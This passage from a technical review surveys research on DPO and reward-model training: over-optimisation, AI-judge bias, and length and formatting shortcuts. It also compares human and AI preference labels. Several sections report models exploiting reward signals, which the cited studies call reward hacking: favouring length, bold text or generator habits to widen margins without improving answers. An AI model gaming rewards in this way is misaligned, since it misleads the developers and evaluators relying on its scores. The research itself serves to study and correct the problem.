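Perfect reward accuracy means only that every margin is positive, and minimising the loss keeps widening them. Zephyr is therefore evidence that memorising the labels need not harm a model, but it doesn't rule out over-optimisation. In a similar experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, and its MT-Bench score fell in the third epoch. With a different base model and different pairs, the peak came earlier.

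### GPT-4 as both labeller and evaluator

GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's training pairs and also scored both chat benchmarks. If three epochs of training led the model to write answers that GPT-4 preferred but people did not, these scores would still have gone up. Tunstall and colleagues call this their main limitation, and note that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers that may be wrong and models trained on its output.

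One of their examples, chosen to illustrate the DPO model's ability in mathematics, shows what such an answer can look like. A company spends $8,000 on software in the first year and halves its spending each year. Asked about the third year, the SFT model answered $8,000. The DPO model correctly answered $2,000, then added an unrequested total for all three years. It listed $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 but gave the total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

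Using the same judge for the preference data and the evaluation doesn't hide every decline. The regression after longer SFT and Gemma's fall in its third epoch both appeared on MT-Bench, so GPT-4 can detect when a model gets worse by GPT-4's standards. A decline that only people would notice could still go undetected. Zephyr's other tests can't rule this out, because they were multiple-choice benchmarks used to compare the finished model with other developers' models, not with its own earlier versions.

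The summary experiments had the opposite arrangement, in which people labelled the data and GPT-4 Turbo gave the scores. Some of the decline in those scores could have come from models learning labellers' preferences that GPT-4 Turbo's scoring did not reward. Neither set of experiments measured how people's opinion of the model changed as training continued.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, give a rough idea of how much it might matter that the same model scores the training data and judges the results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds on pairs scored by GPT-4o, with GPT-4o's own answers among the candidates. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the training data instead, the model kept 62% of that gain. In a similar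 test with Mistral 7B, the figure was 82%.

The missing part of the gain might be due to judge bias, or GPT-4o might be a better teacher. Tsai and colleagues cite a separate estimate of preference leakage that averaged about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the result, and 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family. They also varied the minimum score gap for their pairs from 1 to 5, and the win rate changed by at most 2.4 points. Even with a judge that might favour the trained model, wider gaps brought no clear benefit. All of these results come from single runs.

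### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Reward accuracy on held-out pairs would be a convenient warning sign because it doesn't depend on any judge and training software already reports it, but it tracked win rate poorly in the summary experiments. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the two for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

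Reward accuracy only measures change relative to the reference model, so *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Angelica Chen and colleagues, examines ranking accuracy instead, which is the share of pairs in which the model is more likely to write the chosen completion than the rejected one. On pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, Zephyr's ranking accuracy was 42%, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because chosen completions are usually longer, but the figure was still only 54% when probabilities were averaged per token.

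These numbers are low because DPO starts from the reference model's order and has to overcome it. If the reference model gives the rejected completion a log-probability 30 higher than the chosen one, then with a beta of 0.1 the order reverses only when the margin passes 3. By that point the loss on the pair has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.05, which leaves little for further training to reduce. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's data. When its held-out loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

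They also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate through a single epoch, using a GPT-4 judge and 500 prompts from the training data. Both rose early on. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the held-out loss kept improving. Ordinary overfitting would have raised the held-out loss, so this is a clear case of over-optimisation. Zephyr showed almost the reverse, with chat scores still improving after the usual sign of overfitting appeared.

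In a second test, consistent with this account, Chen and colleagues varied how strongly the reference model influenced the loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when that influence was strong, but not when the model could move further from the reference model. They speculate that widening the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

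Accuracy is more informative for a separate reward model, at least for some uses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering subjects that include factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the model must pick the one good completion out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

In one study, 113 reward models were scored on a benchmark, and each was used to choose among 16 answers from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. Average accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven other tests. A reward model that is better at picking good answers in one test is usually better at it in others, which is close to what best-of-n requires.

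The team also trained chat models against 17 reward models using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The weakest reward models gave poor results. Most of those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced chat models of about the same quality, similar to Tülu 3 8B after DPO.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse when they came from a different line of models than the chat model. One based on Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, worked poorly with a Tülu model, although both descend from the same base model. Training a reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

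Their results also complicate the usual advice to train reward models for only one epoch. Eight of their 18 best models were trained for two epochs, and several of those also worked well in PPO. As with Zephyr, a second pass over the data was not harmful in itself.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports much weaker links. Its rankings of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two older tests had lower correlations. The correlations are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the rankings covered only six models. That would be far too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero.

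### Different tasks peak at different points

So far, quality has mostly meant a single win rate or chat score. When a model is judged on many benchmarks, any single stopping point is a compromise, because the best amount of training differs between tasks. In developing Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores levelled off with less preference data than competition mathematics needed, and that training past the best amount for a task could lower the score on that task.

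Geng and colleagues had seen something similar with their 264,806 pairs from two small Qwen models. They trained models on 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 and all of the pairs, and a subset was typically slightly better than the full set. The differences were small, and choosing the best of several runs slightly favours whichever size scored well by chance.

Larger models also show these trade-offs. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct improved on almost every benchmark after DPO, with AlpacaEval 2 rising from 42.2 to 69.7 and MATH from 74.4 to 86.6. But its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, and its IFEval score from 87.7 to 87.3. Ettinger and colleagues measured these scores only before and after DPO, so it is unclear whether safety fell steadily or only towards the end.

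The reinforcement learning stage that follows DPO in Olmo 3 shows more clearly how one task can improve at another's expense. When the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on following precise instructions, its IFEval scores rose but its AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this. Rewards during training were lower with the mixture than in the single-task runs, yet the finished model did about as well or better on the benchmarks. Part of the extra reward in the single-task runs apparently brought no improvement outside training.

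A model can also get worse after DPO for reasons unrelated to its preference data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the same 32B-over-0.6B Qwen pairs that the Allen Institute made for Olmo 3 Think. DPO converged normally, but the model scored below its SFT version. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Its training included a mechanism to spread tokens evenly among them, which the developers had configured for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched it off, DPO improved answer quality and preserved the model's reasoning. A dense model, which has no such mechanism, had never shown the problem with the same recipe.

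## Length, formatting and model identity as shortcuts to a wide margin

DPO widens the margin on a pair through any difference between the two completions that helps predict the label. These differences can include length, formatting and the generator's habits as well as quality. If the chosen completion is the longer one in 800 of 1,000 pairs, a model that favours longer text orders 80% of the pairs correctly. Favouring length helps with hundreds of pairs, whereas learning that a soft-boiled egg takes six minutes helps with only one, so length can dominate training even if no labeller wanted longer answers.

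### Length

A small length difference in the preference data can make a trained model's answers much longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's conversations and on the Reddit summary comparisons. Chosen completions were on average 5% longer than rejected ones in the first dataset and 8% longer in the second. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower beta values produced longer answers.

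The reward implied by the DPO model had little or no correlation with length among the dataset's own completions, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward among the model's new answers. A check on the labelled pairs would therefore have missed the link with length. Part of that link may be arithmetic, because the reward sums the change in log-probability over every token, and the model tends to write tokens that training made more likely. The result still shows how poorly the pairs constrain answers longer than any they contain.

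Park and colleagues changed the loss to offset the length difference:

loss = −log σ(M + α × (chosen length − rejected length))

Here M is the reward margin, lengths are in tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.01, a chosen completion that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 inside the brackets, which lowers the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen completion is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, so pairs with a shorter chosen completion count for more.

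On Anthropic's data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the correction, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Some early peaks in DPO training may therefore occur because the model learns length first and little else afterwards. The evidence covers one model size, and each win rate was calculated from 256 answers.

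*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the problem to DPO itself. DPO's margin is a sum over tokens, so training has more places to change the margin when a completion is longer. A modified loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

### Length-controlled win rates

AI judges also tend to favour long answers, so a model that has only learned to write more can appear to have improved. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested this by changing one instruction to GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

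To correct for length, the team fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term reflects how good the model is relative to the fixed comparison model. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two models' answers and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term allows for some prompts being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. If the model term were 0.2, the length term 0.6 and the instruction term zero, removing the length term would lower the win rate from 69% to 55%.

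In the test with GPT-4 Turbo, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed the ranking of other models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while a DPO-trained Mistral model that wrote answers more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement was borderline (p = 0.07).

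Geng and colleagues first labelled pairs by model size, then had GPT-4o relabel them. The completions were the same, but the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and did worse on the length-controlled benchmark.

The standard length-controlled win rate corrects only for length, so it still includes any advantage from formatting. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression behind it could include other features, such as lists.

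### Lists, bold text and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (*From Lists to Emojis*, 2024) measured how formatting affects judges. They took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, made a copy of each without it, and recorded which version each judge preferred. An unbiased judge would pick each version about half the time. The table gives the share of 200 pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting ties as half. Zephyr's results use the reward implied by its DPO training.

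| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |

Zephyr learned from GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback but did not pick up GPT-4's bias towards bold text and emoji. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback than in datasets with a single overall preference. They suggest that asking GPT-4 about four specific qualities made it focus on content.

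People who voted on Chatbot Arena also tended to prefer longer answers, bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. It becomes a problem when a model can get more reward by adding lists than by improving what they contain.

Very few biased pairs can teach a reward model to prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback pair containing bold text or lists, then added artificial pairs in which only the chosen completion had the feature. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. The remaining data contained no counterexamples.

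The team then had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and trained it with DPO on the answers each reward model scored highest and lowest. The model's use of bold text and lists rose with every reward model, even the one whose training data contained neither. In a separate experiment, they trained an SFT version of Llama 3 8B in rounds, with new answers and labels each time. One round of 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as a single run on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. On-policy data can improve a model, but it also lets the model keep producing new answers that exploit the labeller's bias.

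Deleting pairs with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. A reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, worked better. The preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53.0%. Accuracy changed little on most of RewardBench and improved on reasoning.

### When each label has one generator

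Delta learning labels completions by which model wrote them, so anything that distinguishes the two generators also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature can do this. If one model writes every chosen completion and another writes every rejected one, the best accuracy from that feature alone is

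accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

The propensity p_c is the share of the chosen generator's completions that have the feature, such as a bulleted list, and p_r is the same share for the rejected generator. The formula assumes the generators write independently.

Suppose the chosen completion has a list with probability 0.8 and the rejected one with probability 0.3. Only the chosen completion has a list in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. In the other 38%, both or neither have one, so a guess is right half the time. Picking the completion with the list, and guessing when the two match, is therefore right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs, which agrees with the formula. Adding prompts doesn't weaken this shortcut, because the same two models still use lists at the same rates.

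An average over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut. If 80% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones contain lists on mathematics prompts, and these rates are reversed on an equal number of chat prompts, lists predict nothing overall. A model that recognises the type of prompt can still use them to identify the preferred response with 75% accuracy on each type.

When a judge ranks outputs from many models, the same model can write the chosen completion for one prompt and the rejected one for another, which weakens the link between style and label. This doesn't remove features that better models generally share, such as longer answers. Another problem with two-model data is that style can be more consistent than quality. Lee and colleagues note that the quality gap can vary widely between pairs from the same two generators.

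### Two-model data against judged data

Curci and colleagues built five datasets using the prompts from OLMo 2 1B's preference dataset, which uses completions from many models and an AI judge. For each new dataset, one larger and one smaller model generated the completions. They then trained the OLMo 2 1B SFT model on each dataset. The last column gives the average change on IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

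| Preference data | Chosen completion longer | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original, many models and a judge | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.44 |

The two-model datasets lowered the score by 0.14 points on average, while the original raised it by 4.80. For six other chat models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B did worse than the original in every case and lowered the average score of three. There was an exception with other generators. Mistral 7B gained 0.80 points from the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 0.52 from the original data.

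Across models and settings, training on two-model data nevertheless gave about 27% higher reward accuracy on the pairs themselves than training on the original data, and wider margins. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model learned generator-specific features without becoming better. A larger quality gap would also make pairs easier to order, so high reward accuracy alone doesn't show that a model used a shortcut. The lack of improvement on benchmarks makes the shortcut explanation more plausible.

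Length can't be the whole explanation. The OLMo 2 pairs had no bias towards longer chosen completions, yet they did worse than the Qwen3 pairs, which had a strong one. The team also used length-normalised DPO, which reduces the effect of length.

To look for other differences, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features in answers to GSM8K questions, including bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around a final answer. A simple classifier used these features to distinguish chosen from rejected completions, with an AUROC of 83% on an OLMo 2 dataset and 100% on another two-model dataset. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen completion above a random rejected one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

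A model could therefore predict the label from formatting alone, without judging whether the mathematics was right. However, the team chose the second dataset as an extreme case and tested only mathematics answers. It also didn't retrain the models without the formatting differences, so the evidence that these differences caused the poor results is indirect.

### Adding generators without a judge

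If generator habits are the problem, using more generators should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tested this with nine models, which they sorted into three tiers by their scores on instruction-following, mathematics and programming benchmarks. In each pair, the chosen completion came from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table gives average changes on seven benchmarks.

| Trained model | Two generators, average of five datasets | Nine generators, no judge | Original data with a judge |
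|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first three models, the extra generators closed between 16% and 39% of the gap to the judged data. Most of the improvement came from IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points. However, its average on the other six benchmarks was about a point lower than with two-model data, and Mistral 7B also did slightly worse on those six.

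A pool of seven generators helped less than the pool of nine for three of the four models. In the pool of seven, each generator wrote only chosen or only rejected completions, so a model could predict the label by identifying the generator. In the pool of nine, the three middle-tier generators wrote both chosen and rejected completions, and together produced a third of all completions. Having the same generators write both kinds may matter more than the number of generators, though the two pools also differed in quality.

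### Why the delta learning results conflict

Geng and colleagues had found that two-model data could match judged data. Both studies measured instruction-following, truthfulness and mathematics, so different benchmarks don't explain the disagreement. The next table averages the changes on the four tests the studies share, although they used somewhat different versions.

| SFT model | Two-model data | Judged data |
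|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (Geng and colleagues) | +9.3 | +9.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B (Geng and colleagues) | +6.1 | +7.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B (Curci and colleagues) | −0.1 | +4.8 |

The main settings differed in several ways:

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Two SFT models, 7B and 8B | One 1B SFT model and six chat models, 1.5B to 8B |
| Generators | Mainly Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Qwen3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 pairs |
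| Pairs per run | 100,000 to 264,806 | 128,000 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 128 |
| Number of updates | About 3,100 to 8,300 | 1,000 |
| Beta | 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 |
| Learning rates for two-model data | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Mostly 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Both studies used length-normalised DPO with the same beta, but at the same learning rate, Geng and colleagues' models received three to eight times as many updates. Curci and colleagues found that higher learning rates often damaged models trained on two-model data, so they tried lower ones. A low rate and only 1,000 updates might have left some models almost unchanged, which would fit average changes close to zero. The judged data produced clear gains in the same number of updates, so a short run can't be the only cause.

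Geng and colleagues also reported the best of several runs, while Curci and colleagues chose their settings on separate benchmarks. Picking the best run could explain some of the close match between two-model and judged data in Geng and colleagues' study, but it is unlikely to explain gains of six to nine points.

The studies also differed in whether chosen or rejected completions were longer. In Geng and colleagues' main dataset, rejected completions averaged 777 tokens and chosen ones 709, so a length shortcut would have favoured shorter answers. They suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, a habit that would be useful to learn to avoid. Curci and colleagues discarded completions that hit the limit. Because a few very long outputs can raise an average, the chosen completion may still have been longer in most of Geng and colleagues' pairs.

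Some of Curci and colleagues' generators may also have been too strong for their smallest model, OLMo 2 1B SFT. It scored 51.9% on GSM8K, while two of the generators, OLMo 2 1B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, scored 67.5% and 79.5%. Each of the three datasets that lowered the SFT model's average score used one of these two generators for the rejected completions. Geng and colleagues had also found that two-model data could do harm when both generators were much better than the model being trained.

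Training on pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's raised OLMo 2 1B's average by 0.67 points, but a development version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct gained 5.7 points from the same two generators on a different set of benchmarks. The choice of generators therefore can't explain the failure by itself. The trained model's size is a plausible factor, since the clear successes came from SFT models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Curci and colleagues' larger models also gained little from two-model data, but they were finished chat models that gained fairly little from judged data too.

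Neither study trained the other's models on its own pairs. Training OLMo 2 1B on the Qwen 2.5 pairs and Tülu 3 8B on the Qwen3 pairs, with the same number of updates, would help separate the effect of the generators from the effect of the model being trained.

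## Human labels and AI labels compared in training

People disagree with one another much more often than a single AI judge disagrees with itself. If noisy labels make over-optimisation worse, a model trained on people's choices should start to decline sooner than one trained on an AI judge's. A fair test needs both kinds of label on the same pairs of outputs, which Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected for *AlpacaFarm*.

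### One set of pairs, three kinds of label

AlpacaFarm starts from Meta's LLaMA 7B after SFT on 10,000 instructions. This model wrote two completions for each of about 10,000 further instructions, and three kinds of labeller chose between them:

- **People:** The team used a 25-question test to select 16 of 34 crowdworkers, who labelled the pairs for about $3,000.
- **Noisy simulated labels:** The team built 13 annotators by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, in different ways. It then reversed a random 25% of the labels.
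- **Consistent AI labels:** GPT-4 chose with a single prompt at temperature zero.

The team trained a reward model on each set of labels. It then optimised the chat model against each reward model with PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n outputs. At several levels of optimisation, a judge compared the chat model's answers with Davinci003's.

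The second column below shows how often a single label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The last column gives the win rate of one PPO model from each condition, as judged by people.

| Training labels | Differs from majority | Judge during optimisation | Decline? | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | People | Yes | 55% |
| Simulated, 25% reversed | 43% | Same 13 annotators, no reversals | Yes | 43% |
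| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | GPT-4 | No | 50% |
| None (SFT model) | | | | 44% |

With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose, peaked and fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate kept rising. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 condition would also have misjudged the methods, because best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO there. When people supplied the labels and judged the results, PPO won 55% of comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 51%. Best-of-16 also won 51%, so increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 1,024 brought no benefit.

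### Why noise might matter

Dubois, Li and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate and therefore easier to exploit. They tested this with best-of-n sampling, adding and removing the variation between annotators and the random label reversals separately. Without the reversals, win rates kept rising with more samples, even with all 13 annotators, so most of the decline came from the reversals. Of the reversal rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that produced a decline, and 17.5% did not.

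Random reversals weaken the evidence without favouring any kind of answer. Suppose labellers choose answers with some useful feature 60% of the time. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers that to 55%. The preference is then half as strong, and detecting it takes about four times as many labels. With only 10,000 pairs, the reward model will make more mistakes, and a search through 1,024 completions is likely to find some that it overrates. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on fewer comparisons perform worse under optimisation.

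However, a decline can occur without noise. Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled every pair without random error, and the gold score still fell. AlpacaFarm also doesn't establish that ordinary human disagreement is enough to cause a decline. The crowdworkers' disagreement rate was 35%. Simulated annotators showed no decline at 26%, without reversals, but did show one at 43%, with reversals.

*CleanRM* (2026) argues that noise varies from pair to pair, so human disagreement is also less evenly spread than random reversals. Random reversals damage clear pairs as much as doubtful ones, so AlpacaFarm's simulation may exaggerate the harm. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree, which would preserve the strong signal from clear pairs.

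### A decline that the AI judge misses

The three AlpacaFarm curves had different judges. GPT-4 scored the models trained on its own labels, as it did for Zephyr, so its scores could have missed a decline that people would notice.

People judged one of these models and preferred its answers to Davinci003's half the time, up from 44% for the SFT model. But that model had trained for only 30 of the full run's 390 PPO steps. The result shows that some training on GPT-4's labels helped by human standards, but it can't show whether people would have seen a decline later in the run.

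In the same comparison, human labels also led GPT-4's by five points, about twice the standard error of the difference. The human labels may have had an advantage because people from the same pool labelled the training pairs and judged the results. Consistency clearly helped among the AI labels, since the noisy simulated ones left the model no better than before PPO.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. They then used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model from the Allen Institute, against that reward model for three epochs. The chat model's AlpacaEval 2 score, which comes from a GPT-4 judge, rose throughout. Its IFEval score peaked after about half an epoch and its GSM8K score after one epoch, and both then fell.

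Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. With a smaller reward model, the weakest penalty gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score but a much lower GSM8K score. Ivison and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval gain to the match between GPT-4's training labels and its test judgements.

So AI labels do not prevent over-optimisation, and a judge from the same family can fail to detect it. IFEval and GSM8K are narrow tests, though, and a lower score on them doesn't mean people would like the model's chat answers less. Neither study had people judge a model after long training on AI labels.

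### Many datasets, one starting model

Human and AI labels can also be compared by how good a model they produce at ordinary training lengths. Ivison and colleagues trained the Tülu 2 13B SFT model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. They counted UltraFeedback twice because they built one version from GPT-4's overall scores and one from the average of its four quality scores. They tested each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The last column averages all six categories, two of which also have their own columns.

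| Dataset | Source of preference | Pairs | Safety | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | AI | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | People | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
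| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca pairs | AI | 12,859 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k (mathematics) | People | 6,949 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| None (SFT model) | | | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
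| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | People | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | People | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The best AI-labelled dataset beat the best human-labelled one by 2.9 points. Most of the apparent advantage of AI labels comes from the high scores of UltraFeedback and Nectar and the low scores of the two Arena datasets. Without these four, the human-labelled datasets average 57.3 and the AI-labelled ones 57.1.

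The Arena results depend heavily on the safety category. Without it, the 2023 votes would average 52.2, the highest of any human-labelled dataset, though still below UltraFeedback's 54.8. Models trained on the votes also followed instructions nearly as well as those trained on UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues think the poor safety scores mean that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic completions. Voters may also simply dislike refusals, which one of the two safety benchmarks rewards when the request is harmful.

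These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labeller, because the prompts, the completions and the number of pairs also change. HelpSteer's modest result is an example. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored HelpSteer's pairs with an independent reward model and found that most contained two completions of similar quality. DPO learns little from such pairs, whether humans or AI models label them.

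The two AlpacaFarm datasets come closest to a controlled test, since their instructions and completions come from the same source. The model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.7 points higher than the one trained on human labels, but the GPT-4 dataset had twice as many pairs, and neither score was far from the SFT model's 56.8. AlpacaFarm's own comparison, judged by people, favoured human labels, so the two studies together do not clearly favour either kind of label.

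### Generators or annotations

Ivison and colleagues also tried to find out why UltraFeedback worked well. They divided the 17 models that generated its responses into three groups by the average score GPT-4 gave them. From each group they built 10,000 pairs, each matching the best response to a prompt with a randomly chosen one.

| Generators | Average GPT-4 score of each model | Trained model's average |
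|---|---|---|
| Strongest four, including GPT-4 | 4.12 to 4.50 | 57.3 |
| Middle seven, including Llama 2 70B Chat | 3.63 to 3.95 | 58.1 |
| Weakest six, including Falcon-40B | 2.57 to 3.44 | 57.5 |

The strongest generators produced the lowest average, though by less than a point. The team concludes that GPT-4's judgments of which completion was better mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the completions.

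The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Generator strength mattered little, but GPT-4 labelled all three subsets, so the results can't show how much the labels mattered. The evidence on labels comes from the two full versions of UltraFeedback, which use the same pool of completions. Changing from one overall score to an average of four raised the result by 0.7 points, about as much as the generator groups differed from each other. The strongest generators may also have been at a disadvantage because their scores were close together, leaving less contrast within each pair.

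The choice of prompts made a similar difference. Training on about 20,000 pairs gave a score of 58.9 with FLAN prompts and 57.9 with ShareGPT prompts. Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone lowered the truthfulness score slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7. Ivison and colleagues removed those prompts from the full dataset, so they can't explain the 12.7-point gain in truthfulness from training on it.

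No subset scored close to the 61.0 of the full dataset, which had about three to 75 times as many pairs. Size and variety together may therefore explain more of UltraFeedback's success than any one group of generators or prompts.

### Combining people and AI judges

Developers can combine human and AI labels, most simply by pooling datasets. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on about 260,000 pairs, combining UltraFeedback and Nectar with human labels and StackExchange votes. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone. But when they used each reward model to train a chat model with PPO, the one trained on the pooled data led to a slightly lower average score, 61.6 compared with 62.2.

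*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats an AI judge's preferences as an imperfect approximation of people's. It combines a small human-labelled dataset with a larger AI-labelled one while allowing for the judge's bias, and reports better results than simply pooling the two.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses people to guide the AI judges. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking them in two stages.

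In the first stage, people verified a small set of pairs, which were used to test a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs. The pipeline then searched for unverified pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, and a group of language models labelled them, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage needed no further human work. It kept pairs whose original label agreed with the trained reward models and sent doubtful pairs to the language models.

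In a single round, the team measured how much each type of labeller improved the reward model's average score on several benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking added 2.3 points. Giving the language models human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points over unguided AI labelling, at little extra cost.

A second test varied what the human annotators had to work with:

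| What annotators had | Reward model's average |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two completions | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

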